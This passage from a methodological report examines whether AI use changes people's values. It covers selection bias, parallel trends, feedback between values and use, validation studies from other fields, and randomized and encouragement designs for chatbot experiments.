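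Measuring W before AI use helps with part of this, since using a chatbot in 2024 can't change an answer from 2021. A W measured after AI use begins can reintroduce the bias. Using warmth towards AI from the earlier bad-control example as W would again give a spurious effect of +0.5, by the formula Liu and colleagues derive for a proxy that the treatment affects.

Proximal methods assume, as the strong objection does, that nobody measured the conviction behind a refusal. They need only two suitable proxies for it. A defender of the objection could reply that refusers differ in two hidden ways, in how much they value autonomy and in how firmly they hold that value. The simple two-stage regression allows for only one hidden quantity, so one pair of proxies wouldn't be enough. The objection would then depend on whether a panel included a question about firmness in 2021, which is a practical problem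 rather than an impossibility.

### Why parallel trends may fail

The arrow from V0 to A is itself a reason to doubt comparisons of changes. Renson, Dukes and Shahn (2025), in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies*, assume that any two variables with an open route between them in a causal diagram are correlated, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. Under this assumption, researchers can reject parallel trends whenever the earlier outcome affects who gets the treatment, as it does when people refuse AI because of their values. Parallel trends holds in the perfectly stable version of the cutoff example only because every difference between two people in 2021 remains at full size in 2026, which is the kind of exact balance the assumption excludes.

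Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, give a simple case that shows why. Applied to autonomy, the case assumes that people either value it highly or don't, that everyone who does refuses AI, and that everyone else adopts it. Without AI, refusers could then only stay at the high value or fall, while adopters could only stay at the low value or rise. Any change would narrow the gap between the groups, so parallel trends holds only if nobody would have changed.

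Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, derive the general condition. If people can select into a group based on anything up to the baseline, including the baseline outcome, the best prediction of a person's later distance from the average must equal their distance at baseline. When the carry-over is a constant other than 1, this part of the bias equals the carry-over minus 1, multiplied by the baseline gap. In the cutoff example that is −0.1 × −1.81, or the +0.18 in the table. When the baseline gap is large, even a small departure from 1 can therefore produce a large bias.

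Ghanem and colleagues see this in real data from the NSW job-training programme in the United States, where a randomized experiment provides the correct estimate. Comparing changes without covariates gave a large bias, and the trainees had differed greatly from the comparison group before the programme. Adjusting for covariates reduced both the initial difference and the bias. A study of AI could likewise match adopters and non-users on age, education and occupation, and then compare their changes. Tennant and colleagues show that adding the baseline score itself to a comparison of changes gives the same result as baseline adjustment.

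Comparing changes is easier to justify if people refuse AI because of a lasting trait rather than how they felt in a particular year. Job trainees' earnings, for example, typically dipped in the year before training because they had lost a job, and would have partly recovered anyway. The values of someone who swore off chatbots during a month of bad news about AI might also drift back on their own. But if someone refuses because they have always disliked being told what to do, and that trait adds the same amount to their autonomy score every year, parallel trends can hold even though the trait caused the refusal. Principled refusal sounds more like a trait than a mood, so the case for comparing changes is stronger than it appears from the causal diagram alone.

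However, even a lasting trait can affect how much people's values change. Suppose economic insecurity lowers most people's concern for autonomy by 0.3 over five years, but refusers hold the value more firmly and fall by only 0.1. AI would then appear to have lowered adopters' concern for autonomy by 0.2. The questionnaire's scale can also distort the comparison. If it stops at 7, refusers near the top have little room to rise, so a trend that raises everyone's real concern for autonomy equally would show up mainly among adopters.

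Refusing AI may also strengthen the values behind it. People who give up an easier way of working may come to value autonomy more as they justify that choice to themselves. They may also find other refusers who praise them for holding out. We don't know how strong either process is among refusers, but a baseline score can't correct for changes that happen after it is measured. If refusal raised refusers' autonomy by 0.2, AI would appear to lower autonomy by 0.2 even if values were otherwise stable and the baseline was exact. With a noisy baseline, the two methods would give −0.20 and −0.76, and the true effect of zero would lie outside that range.

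Comparing adopters with non-adopters who did not refuse AI because of their values avoids most of this problem, since a person who has never needed a chatbot has no sacrifice to justify. It also fits the question better, because an adopter who had gone without AI would not necessarily have become a campaigner against it. The hardening of refusers' values therefore does not show what adopters' values would have been without AI.

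Refusers are also exposed to AI indirectly, through colleagues, schools and companies that use it, and this can change their values too. If using AI lowered adopters' autonomy by 0.3 and living among its users lowered refusers' by 0.1, comparing the two groups' changes would give −0.2. That is a reasonable estimate of what a person's own use adds in a society full of AI, but it understates how much lower adopters' autonomy is than it would be in a society without AI. If AI changed everyone equally, whether or not they used it, the estimate would be zero. Refusers might also react against the AI around them and move the opposite way, which would make the estimate too large.

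A panel with several waves before 2022 lets researchers check whether the values of future adopters and future refusers were already diverging. This check is useful, but Renson and colleagues caution that parallel trends beforehand are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends afterwards. Earlier waves also cannot reveal hardening or indirect exposure, because both begin only once people have an AI to refuse.

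### When values and use keep affecting each other

So far, this report has described the choice to use AI as a single decision. In practice people start, cut back and start again, and their values may shift along the way. The best illustration is a study of loneliness rather than values. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, asking how emotionally isolated they felt and how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions.

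People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people whose use increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is the more stable trait, so one would expect chatbots to change it less. If she is right, deeply held values should also change slowly, and a year may be too short to detect the change.

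Measurement error is another possible explanation, because isolation was measured with a single question, and single questions are usually noisy. If an analysis corrects incompletely for how isolated people already were, the isolation it missed can lead to both more chatbot use and more isolation later, as with the 0.56 left over after adjusting for noisy autonomy scores. Dropout is also a concern, since only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. In a separate experiment that Dunn worked on, students randomly assigned to a supportive chatbot did no better on loneliness than students assigned to keep a journal. This fits the idea that chatbots don't relieve loneliness but doesn't show that they worsen it.

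Ordinary adjustment fails under this kind of feedback, even when every measurement is exact. Suppose everyone starts with an autonomy score of 5, and a randomly chosen half use AI in the first year. Each year of use lowers a person's score by 0.2, so two years lower it by 0.4. During the first year, unrelated events also raise or lower each person's score by half a point. In the second year, 80% of people now below 5 use AI, compared with 20% of those above 5.

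People who used AI in both years end up with an average autonomy score of 4.3, and people who never used it average 5.3. The raw difference of −1.0 is too large because low scores led people to use AI in the second year. Adjusting for the score after the first year removes that bias but gives only −0.2, because it holds constant a score that already includes the first year's effect. That score is both a confounder for the second year's use and a result of the first year's, so the estimate is wrong whether or not a researcher adjusts for it.

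Epidemiologists have developed *g-methods* for this situation. One of them weights people by how unusual their choice was, given their history. People above 5 had a 20% chance of using AI in the second year, so each one who used it counts as five people. People below 5 had an 80% chance, so each one who used it counts as 1.25. With these weights, people who used AI in both years average 4.6 and people who never used it average 5.0, which gives the correct difference of −0.4.

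G-methods need panels that record values, AI use, and anything else that affects both at every wave. They don't correct measurement error. Tennant and colleagues added to their simulation a confounder that itself depended on the exposure. Ordinary baseline adjustment then gave 2.4 kg instead of the true 6.0 kg. A g-method recovered the true value from exact weight measurements, but gave 9.1 kg from a single noisy baseline measurement. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* combines proxies for hidden confounders with a g-method for treatments that change over time. Weighting also requires overlap at every wave, which fails for anyone who would refuse AI whatever happened.

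## Studies that separated selection from influence

All these corrections rest on assumptions that researchers can't yet test with data on AI. In other fields, researchers have compared self-selected groups and then checked the results against records from before people chose or against a randomized experiment. In several of these cases, as with AI, an experience may seem to have changed people when it only attracted people who were already different.

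### Economics students

Economics students have a reputation for selfishness, and critics blame their courses, which often assume that people act out of self-interest. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Economics majors defected about 60% of the time, and other students about 39%.

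Frank and colleagues themselves noted that such evidence is weak because economists may have been more self-interested to begin with, which may be partly why they chose economics. Other games gave similar results. Etzioni (2015) describes an experiment by Carter and Irons in which one player proposed how to split a sum of money and the other could accept or leave them both with nothing. Economics students were much more likely to offer small amounts. But using a different game doesn't solve the selection problem, because these students had also chosen economics.

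Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, doubted that economics students were less cooperative outside the laboratory. They left envelopes of cash in classrooms, and people returned 56% of those left in economics classes but only 31% of those left in other classes. Replying in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) accepted that the evidence from field experiments and classroom surveys was ambiguous. They argued instead that economics training encourages the view that people are mainly self-interested, that people who hold this view expect others to defect, and that people who expect defection usually defect themselves.

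The hypothetical research team used the same kind of argument to claim that chatbots erode autonomy. Every causal step in such an argument could be real, and most of the observed difference between users and refusers could still have existed before the users started using chatbots.

To separate selection from influence, researchers needed to observe students before their first lecture. Every semester, the University of Zurich asks its students to give a few francs to either of two funds, one for students short of money and one for foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) used the records of these decisions, including those new students made before taking any courses. An earlier version, *Political Economists Are Neither Selfish nor Indoctrinated* (Frey and Meier, 2001), had more than 96,500 observations. Business students gave less than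 others, but Frey and Meier attribute this to who chose to study business, because the training didn't make students give less.

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did a similar study at the University of Washington that followed each student's donations and microeconomics courses over time. They also found that economics majors were less likely to give because of selection. The courses had no detectable effect on majors but did seem to make other students less likely to give.

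If the people who choose to use AI are also the ones it changes least, it could leave adopters' values unchanged but still change the values of refusers whose employers made them use it. Bauman and Rose's result is a reason not to apply an estimate for adopters to everybody, though it doesn't prove that AI works this way.

The choice of outcome also matters, because people can change what they do or how they answer a survey without changing the value being studied. The two organizations at Washington were lobby groups. One campaigned on consumer protection and other public issues, and the other on tuition and student aid. A student who had just learned an argument against subsidized tuition might stop giving without becoming less generous. Similarly, someone who has used chatbots for a year might disagree more with "I prefer to work things out for myself" because they have changed their mind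 about what chatbots are good for, even though they value independence as much as before.

Economics is a mild test in one respect, since few students avoid it because they think it's wrong.

### Soldiers and objectors

Military service is a closer parallel. Germany drafted young men until 2011, and those who objected for reasons of conscience could do civilian service instead, often in hospitals and care homes. Many probably just chose the option they preferred, so the men in civilian service, like people who don't use AI, were a mix of principled refusers and others.

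*Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) followed German men from high school onwards. Those who later joined the military were already less agreeable, less prone to worry and less open to new experience than those who didn't. After training, the recruits were less agreeable than a comparison group who had done civilian service, and the difference was still there five years later, when the men had gone on to college or work.

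Selection and influence seem to have worked in the same direction here. Researchers who surveyed the men only at age 25 would have attributed the whole difference in agreeableness to the army. Attributing it all to selection would also have been wrong, because it would have missed a lasting change. Some of the apparent change could still come from imperfect measurement of the men's earlier personalities, as in the noisy-baseline examples. It's also hard to tell which group changed because of its service, since looking after patients for a year might make a man more agreeable. The same problem arises with AI refusers, since someone who won't ask a chatbot for advice may ask a friend instead, and the friend can change their values too.

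*Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) studied a case in which a lottery had removed selection. In 1969 the United States assigned draft numbers to birth dates at random, and men with low numbers were the most likely to have to fight in Vietnam. The study used a panel survey that interviewed high school seniors in 1965 and again in 1973. By 1973, men with low numbers had become more antiwar, more liberal and more likely to vote for Democrats than men with high numbers. They were also more likely to have abandoned the party they had identified with as teenagers, and traces of the difference remained in the 1990s.

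A man's politics can't affect his birth date, so the selection gap between men with low and high draft lottery numbers is zero on average. The study is therefore good evidence that an event in early adulthood can change political attitudes for decades, and that selection doesn't always explain a difference between groups.

However, Erikson and Stoker found that military service didn't account for the effect of a low lottery number on men's attitudes, which suggests that being at risk of the draft was enough to change them. Anyone who used the lottery to estimate how *serving* affects men's politics would have mistaken the effects of fear and anger about the draft for effects of service. An employer's order to use AI could likewise change what workers think about autonomy before they use it.

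### Students who chose their own lesson

The studies described so far show whether selection happened, but not whether adjusting for covariates would have corrected it. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) tested this in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?* They gave 445 psychology students a set of tests and questionnaires, then randomly divided them into two arms. In one arm, the researchers randomly assigned 235 students to a 15-minute lesson in either vocabulary or algebra. In the other, 210 students chose their lesson, and 62% picked vocabulary. Students from both arms attended the same sessions, and everyone took the same final test in both subjects.

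The first arm gives the right answer, apart from sampling error. The second arm is an observational study of students from the same pool, so the researchers could adjust its results and compare them with the first arm's. In one method, they sorted students into five bands by *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a student with given covariates would choose vocabulary, and compared the two lessons within each band.

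| Estimate | Gain in mathematics (out of 18) | Bias removed | Gain in vocabulary (out of 30) | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 4.01 | | 8.25 | |
| Students' own choice, unadjusted | 5.01 | 0% | 9.00 | 0% |
| Regression, all covariates | 3.85 | 84% | 8.21 | 94% |
| Propensity bands, all covariates | 3.72 | 71% | 8.15 | 86% |
| Propensity bands, demographics only | 4.84 | 17% | 8.77 | 30% |

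The adjustment in the last row is close to what most analysts of an AI survey could do. It uses only sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, which Shadish and colleagues call predictors of convenience, and it leaves most of the bias in place. When they also adjusted for these covariates within the bands, the bias in mathematics became slightly larger than with no adjustment. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, because the groups matched well on the demographics but still differed in many other ways.

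Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *The Importance of Covariate Selection in Controlling for Selection Bias in Observational Studies*, reanalyzed the data to find out which covariates reduced selection bias. Nearly all of the reduction came from earlier tests similar to the outcome and questions about which subject students preferred. Demographics and personality contributed little.

The correlations in the original study help explain this. Preferring literature to mathematics, which students reported before choosing a lesson, had a correlation of 0.39 with choosing vocabulary, the highest of any covariate. It also had correlations of 0.42 with the final vocabulary score and −0.43 with the final mathematics score. Age, sex and marital status had almost no correlation with the choice.

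For AI, the equivalents would be a baseline score on the value under study and a question, asked before people had access to chatbots, on how they felt about letting a machine do their thinking. Adjustment should have failed in this study if, as the strong version of the objection holds, a choice always reveals something that no questionnaire captured.

I would put more weight on the contrast between the good covariates and the demographic ones than on the exact percentages.

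The unadjusted estimates were off by only 1.00 and 0.75 points, and each difference has a standard error of a little over 0.6. The true bias in mathematics could therefore be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 2.3 points, and the "84% removed" is a percentage of that uncertain number. Shadish and colleagues describe the evidence that the two arms differed as borderline.

### Whether this holds for principled refusal

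Choosing algebra over vocabulary is not a moral decision, and every student in the experiment had agreed to take either lesson. In a comment published with the study, the statisticians Little, Long and Lin point out that randomized trials leave out people who aren't willing to be randomized. They had worked on data from a trial of two programmes for older women with heart disease. Like the experiment, the trial assigned some women at random and let others choose. Nearly two-thirds of the women refused the arm they were put in.

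Principled refusers would presumably refuse at an even higher rate if the trial required them to use a chatbot. So researchers may never have an experimental result to check an adjusted estimate against for the most committed refusers. Adjustment might still work for them, but a success among willing students can't show whether it does.

Even with this trivial choice, the two groups did not fully overlap. Donald Rubin calculated in another of the comments that nearly a quarter of the students who chose their own lesson had no match with a similar propensity score among those who chose the other lesson. Students who loved mathematics almost always picked mathematics. Regression covered the unmatched students by extrapolating, apparently without much harm, but there is less reason to trust extrapolation from people who mildly dislike AI to people who think using it is wrong.

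A third difference is the size of the effect relative to selection. The algebra lesson raised scores by four points and selection added one, so removing most of the bias left a good estimate. With AI, selection could be several times larger than the effect. In the example where autonomy and reluctance to use AI correlate at 0.3, the selection gap is 0.54 standard deviations. Removing 84% of that gap leaves 0.09, nearly as large as a real effect of 0.1. Under the strict cutoff, removing the same share would leave 0.29. An adjustment that worked well for the algebra lesson could therefore be useless for measuring a small change in values.

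The study was also short. The students took their first tests, had 15 minutes of teaching, and took the final test in a single visit. Jennifer Hill, a third commentator, thinks the design is most informative about treatments like this one, with strong effects and a short gap between the tests. Several years of AI use is long enough for the quitting, drift and hardening described earlier to occur.

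The experiment is still the best evidence against the claim that adjustment must fail when people choose for themselves. It applies best to people who would rather not use AI but could imagine doing so, as long as a survey asked about their reasons early enough, and least to people who would refuse under any circumstances.

### Five thousand covariates that weren't enough

Adjustment can do badly even with far more data, as research on advertising shows. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used 15 experiments in which Facebook withheld an advertisement from a random group of users, which gave the true effect of each campaign. The researchers then ignored the random assignment and compared people who had seen the advertisement with people who hadn't, adjusting for extensive data on their demographics and behaviour. The adjusted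 estimates often differed greatly from the experimental ones.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 features of each user. In the experiments, the median campaign raised outcomes late in the buying process, such as purchases, by 5%. The median estimate was 24% with the better of two adjustment methods, which used machine learning, and 64% with the other, which matched users on propensity scores.

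Shadish and colleagues did better with 25 covariates than Gordon and colleagues did with thousands, probably because the 25 included the reason for the choice. Facebook's system selects people for an advertisement partly by predicting how they will respond, and people also see more advertisements when they spend more time online. Even a long record of someone's past behaviour may not show that they decided that morning to buy shoes. The effects of advertising are also small, so even a little remaining selection bias can be larger than the effect being measured.

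Like Facebook, AI companies have enormous logs of what their users do. These logs could help researchers compare heavy users with light ones, but they contain nothing about people who have never opened the app, and they rarely record why someone cut back. Answers to a few good questions about values, asked in 2021, would probably be more useful.

Observational studies have matched experiments more closely in other comparisons than in the advertising ones. The Incidental Economist's *Methods* quotes a review by Cook, Shadish and Wong, who found a "strong but still imperfect correspondence" between the two. Researchers claimed that the two methods gave different results in only two of the studies reviewed, and the observational part of both was particularly weak. Agreement was good when researchers knew how people had come to be in each group, or had carefully matched whole groups on earlier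 scores, especially groups from the same area.

Learning how principled refusers came to reject AI is more realistic than it sounds because, unlike Facebook's algorithm, they can explain their decisions, and many want to. But their explanations must date from before the study period. Analysts also need explanations from adopters in that earlier period, to identify those who had the same misgivings but used AI anyway.

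An experiment and an observational study can also disagree for reasons other than unmeasured confounding. Hill describes an example from medicine in a comment on Shadish and colleagues. In the Nurses' Health Study, women on hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease, but a randomized trial found that the therapy did harm. The observational study had compared current users with women who had never used hormones, which left out everyone who had started and then stopped. Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the nurses' data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who weren't using it and adjusting for other differences. Their results were quite similar to the trial's.

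This supports comparing people from the moment they start using AI, including those who later quit. Doing so would have prevented the reversal in the earlier example of the 100 quitters.

### A four-week trial of chatbots

One AI study contains both kinds of comparison. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

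The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in.

The two results are about different things, so the randomized one doesn't show that the other is due only to selection. Participants were randomly assigned a kind of chatbot but chose how much to use it, so heavier use could be harmful even if the kind makes no difference. Each of the nine combinations also had only about 109 people, too few to detect small effects reliably.

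The trial shows that randomizing one part of an experience doesn't remove self-selection from the rest. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the comparison of heavy and light users is as self-selected as any survey. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more, as they did in Folk and Dunn's panel. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't account for a participant whose relationship ended in the second week, and who then used the chatbot more and felt lonelier.

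Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were more emotionally dependent on it. Those feelings could have led to the dependence or grown along with it, so they may be bad controls.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it has no comparison group to show what four weeks without one would have been like. The trial also measured psychosocial outcomes rather than values, and someone can become lonelier in a month without caring any more or less about autonomy, tradition or honest work. Principled refusers presumably didn't enroll, because taking part meant agreeing to use a chatbot.

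## Ways to vary AI use independently of values

Researchers can avoid the self-selection that remained in the four-week chatbot trial only if something other than people's values determines who uses AI. Random assignment is the surest way to achieve this. Bans, outages and employers' rules can partly achieve it, but with each of them, values can still affect who ends up using AI.

### Experiments that assigned a chatbot

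In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) randomly assigned 200 U.S. adults either to talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed text that the same three models had helped to write. Participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner wants to stay, and answered 19 questions from Schwartz's values questionnaire after each one. The chatbot group used AI only for the second dilemma, and the chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

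Participants who had talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had only read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. It came mostly from values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, in a session that typically lasted under half an hour.

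Because the experiment randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot, the first result is good evidence that an ordinary conversation can change how people answer a values questionnaire. But the comparison group also read AI-written text, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading. The conversations also took about four minutes longer.

We can be less sure that the shift faded than that it occurred. With 50 people per group, Rahman and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between two chatbots only if it was at least 0.37 points, or 0.44 standard deviations. Roughly the same limit should apply to comparisons with the readers, so the researchers could easily have missed a lasting shift of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. They also didn't score self-direction separately, so we can't learn much about autonomy from the experiment.

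Teng and colleagues, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, did find lasting effects, but their chatbot was instructed to persuade people. Fifty-three young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

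Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of the acts the chatbot had defended was 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 right after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. The chatbot had also argued for strictness with 26 people, and their ratings shifted more, from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of the acts from the neutral conversations barely changed, and participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

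The sample is small, and because the first rating set the direction, regression to the mean could explain some of the change. The acts in the neutral condition started at about 5.5 on average, so they don't show how far the more extreme ratings would have drifted back on their own. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses rule out regression to the mean. With two outliers removed, their overall comparison of the two chatbots at two weeks, which ignores direction, was only just significant (p = 0.043).

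Even if the effect is as large as it looks, it shows what a chatbot can do when told to change people's minds. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a cover letter are using one without that instruction. A judgment about one manager's nepotism is also narrower than a value such as fairness or loyalty.

In a larger experiment, *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three ordinary work tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to. Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

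This is direct evidence for the earlier warning about adjusting for attitudes to AI, since about half an hour was enough to change them.

The ChatGPT group also placed themselves further to the left politically, which is closer to a change in values. But Haslberger and colleagues doubt that the tasks changed anyone's basic ideology. They asked about political orientation right after questions about social policy, where the ChatGPT group had given more left-wing answers, so people may have wanted to sound consistent.

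Principled refusers are mostly missing from this experiment because everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account. Although 23% of participants said they never used it, someone who thinks using AI is wrong is unlikely to have signed up. Excluding refusers before random assignment keeps the comparison between the two groups fair, but the result applies only to people willing to open an account.

### From half an hour to several years

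None of these experiments can measure the effects of years of use. A shift that fades by the next task might leave no lasting change after a thousand conversations, or it might leave a tiny one each time. If each conversation left a change of 0.0002 standard deviations, a thousand would add up to 0.2, but no feasible experiment could detect the effect of a single conversation.

Long use also changes things that a short session doesn't. Someone who has asked a chatbot for advice every day for three years may ask friends less often, or have taken a different job. These changes could affect their values more than anything the chatbot wrote. People may also get bored with chatbots or learn to ignore their advice, in which case the effect of a first conversation would be larger than the long-run effect.

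Most participants in recent experiments have presumably used chatbots before. For them, the experiment adds one more conversation to a history of use, so the scores from before that conversation don't measure baseline values (V0).

A longer trial is possible in principle. The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* describes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 people. One group would get free access to a chatbot, another would get the same chatbot with instructions to present several perspectives, and a third would get neither. Political attitudes would be the main outcome. With 200 to 300 people per group, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would be about 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations, even if everyone did as asked.

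People probably wouldn't keep to their assigned groups. The main risks the proposal lists are that people given the chatbot may not use it and that people in the third group may use a different one. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimated that 13% of the control group used AI during a single monitored task. The researchers had direct evidence for 6% and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in the length of people's answers. The share would surely be higher over six months at home, with chatbots built into search engines.

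### When refusers drop out

Researchers can randomly assign people to use AI, but people can still refuse. *Opting Out of Generative AI* (Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski, 2025) reports such refusals in a German experiment on political attitudes. The researchers asked 1,636 people to form an opinion of a renewable energy law. They asked one group to think about it and write down their view, another to search online, and a third to use Perplexity, an AI search tool that needed no account.

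In the AI group, 51% avoided the task, compared with 30.9% in the search group and 16.8% in the group that only had to think. Those who avoided it gave up a payment. Ulloa and colleagues argue that the AI task was easier than the search task, since people only had to click a link, type a question and copy another link.

Principled refusal is only one possible reason people avoided the AI task. Those who avoided it tended to be older and less educated, and fewer of them had used a chatbot before, so they may have avoided it because AI was unfamiliar. They were no more anxious about AI than the people who completed the task. Ulloa and colleagues didn't measure moral or religious values, so nobody knows how many of the 374 people who avoided the task thought using AI was wrong.

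In a study of values, the two groups would differ more in missing data than the avoidance rates of 51% and 30.9% suggest. Of the 137 people who avoided the search task, only 60 left the survey. The others submitted no link or something irrelevant and carried on. In the AI group, nobody could continue without a valid link, so all 374 people who avoided the task left. A researcher who measured values at the end would have had no score for 51% of the AI group and about 14% of the search group.

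Suppose 14% of each group drop out for reasons unrelated to autonomy, and the AI group also loses the people most reluctant to use AI. If reluctance and autonomy correlate at 0.3, as in the earlier examples, those who remain in the AI group will score about 0.21 standard deviations lower on autonomy than those who remain in the search group. Even with perfect random assignment, this selection gap would be about twice as large as a real effect of 0.1.

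Making no assumptions about the missing people doesn't help much either. If the remaining 49% average 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, the average for everyone assigned to AI could be anywhere from 3.0 to 6.0.

The remedy is to let people refuse the task and still answer the final questions. Researchers can then compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they did what they were asked, which statisticians call an *intention-to-treat* comparison. Because values did not influence the assignment, the two groups, including refusers, are alike on average.

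### Encouraging people to use AI

An intention-to-treat comparison measures the effect of being *asked* to use AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it if many people say no. Researchers can plan for refusals with a *randomized encouragement design*, in which they encourage a random half of the participants to use AI, perhaps with a free subscription, and leave everyone free to decide. According to *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024), such designs are becoming more popular because people often don't comply with an assigned treatment and forcing them can be unethical.

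Suppose 40% of people use AI without encouragement and 60% use it with encouragement. The participants then fall into three types:

- *Always-takers* (40%) use AI either way.
- *Compliers* (20%) use it only if encouraged.
- *Never-takers* (40%) don't use it either way.

Random assignment puts the same mix of types in both groups. Always-takers use AI in both groups and never-takers in neither, so they contribute nothing to the difference in average values. Only the compliers differ, because they use AI in one group and go without it in the other. The difference in average values is therefore 0.2 times the effect of AI on compliers. Dividing by 0.2 recovers that effect, and this is the *Wald estimator*:

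effect on compliers = difference in average later values / difference in the share using AI

If the encouraged group scores 0.02 standard deviations higher on autonomy, the estimated effect among the people the encouragement persuaded is 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1 standard deviations.

Researchers have already used this method to study AI, though not its effects on values. In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), a random group of students in a large online coding class got access to GPT-4, and the outcome was exam performance. *The GPT Surprise* also explains why the estimate covers only compliers, the students whose choice the offer affected: the study can't show what AI would do to anyone else. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the retailer Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer service agents access to an AI assistant, and researchers used that access to estimate how actually using the assistant affected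 their work.

The calculation needs two assumptions beyond random assignment, and both are harder to defend for values than for exam marks.

One assumption behind the Wald estimate is that encouragement doesn't put anybody off using AI. A *defier* would have used AI if left alone but stops because they were encouraged to use it. Suppose that 23% of people are compliers and 3% are defiers, so that encouragement still raises use by 20 points. If AI raises autonomy by 0.1 in compliers and would raise it by 0.5 in defiers, the average difference in autonomy is 0.23 × 0.1 − 0.03 × 0.5, or 0.008. Dividing by the 0.20 rise in use gives a Wald estimate of 0.04, less than half the true effect on compliers. People who value autonomy are the most likely to be defiers, so this is a real concern when measuring AI's effect on autonomy.

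The other assumption is that encouragement affects values only by getting people to use AI. This is fairly safe when the outcome is exam marks, because an email offering a chatbot doesn't teach anyone to program. But a series of emails about how much time AI could save might annoy refusers and make them care more about autonomy. If the emails raised the never-takers' scores by 0.05, the group average would rise by 0.02, and the Wald estimate would be 0.1 even if AI had no effect. The Vietnam draft lottery has the same flaw when used to measure the effects of military service.

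For this reason, a plain offer of free access is better than a persuasive message. Researchers could also send the comparison group the same number of emails, offering other software.

Researchers must also decide how much use counts as AI use. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), companies gave randomly chosen workers a licence for Microsoft's assistant Copilot, but many didn't use it regularly. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of using it in at least half of the weeks. This estimate attributes the whole difference between workers with and without a licence to the regular users. A study of values that used the same method would overstate the effect of regular use if occasional use also changed people's values.

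### The price of a weak push

A study needs a very large sample if its encouragement changes AI use for only a few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 15.7 / d² people per group, where d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The table assumes that using AI always has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

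| Design | Difference in AI use | Difference in average values | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does as assigned | 100 points | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Some people don't comply | 70 points | 0.07 | 3,200 |
| Encouragement raises use from 40% to 60% | 20 points | 0.02 | 39,200 |
| The same, adjusted for baseline values | 20 points | 0.02 | 18,900 |

The second row takes its difference in AI use from the single-task experiment, in which 13% of the control group used AI. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.72 between baseline and later scores, as in the earlier examples. Noise in the baseline questionnaire only reduces precision here, because random assignment has already made the groups alike.

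Even 18,900 people per group is far more than any of the experiments described so far had. An AI company could recruit that many by giving free subscriptions to randomly chosen people on a waiting list, but the list wouldn't include anyone who refuses AI.

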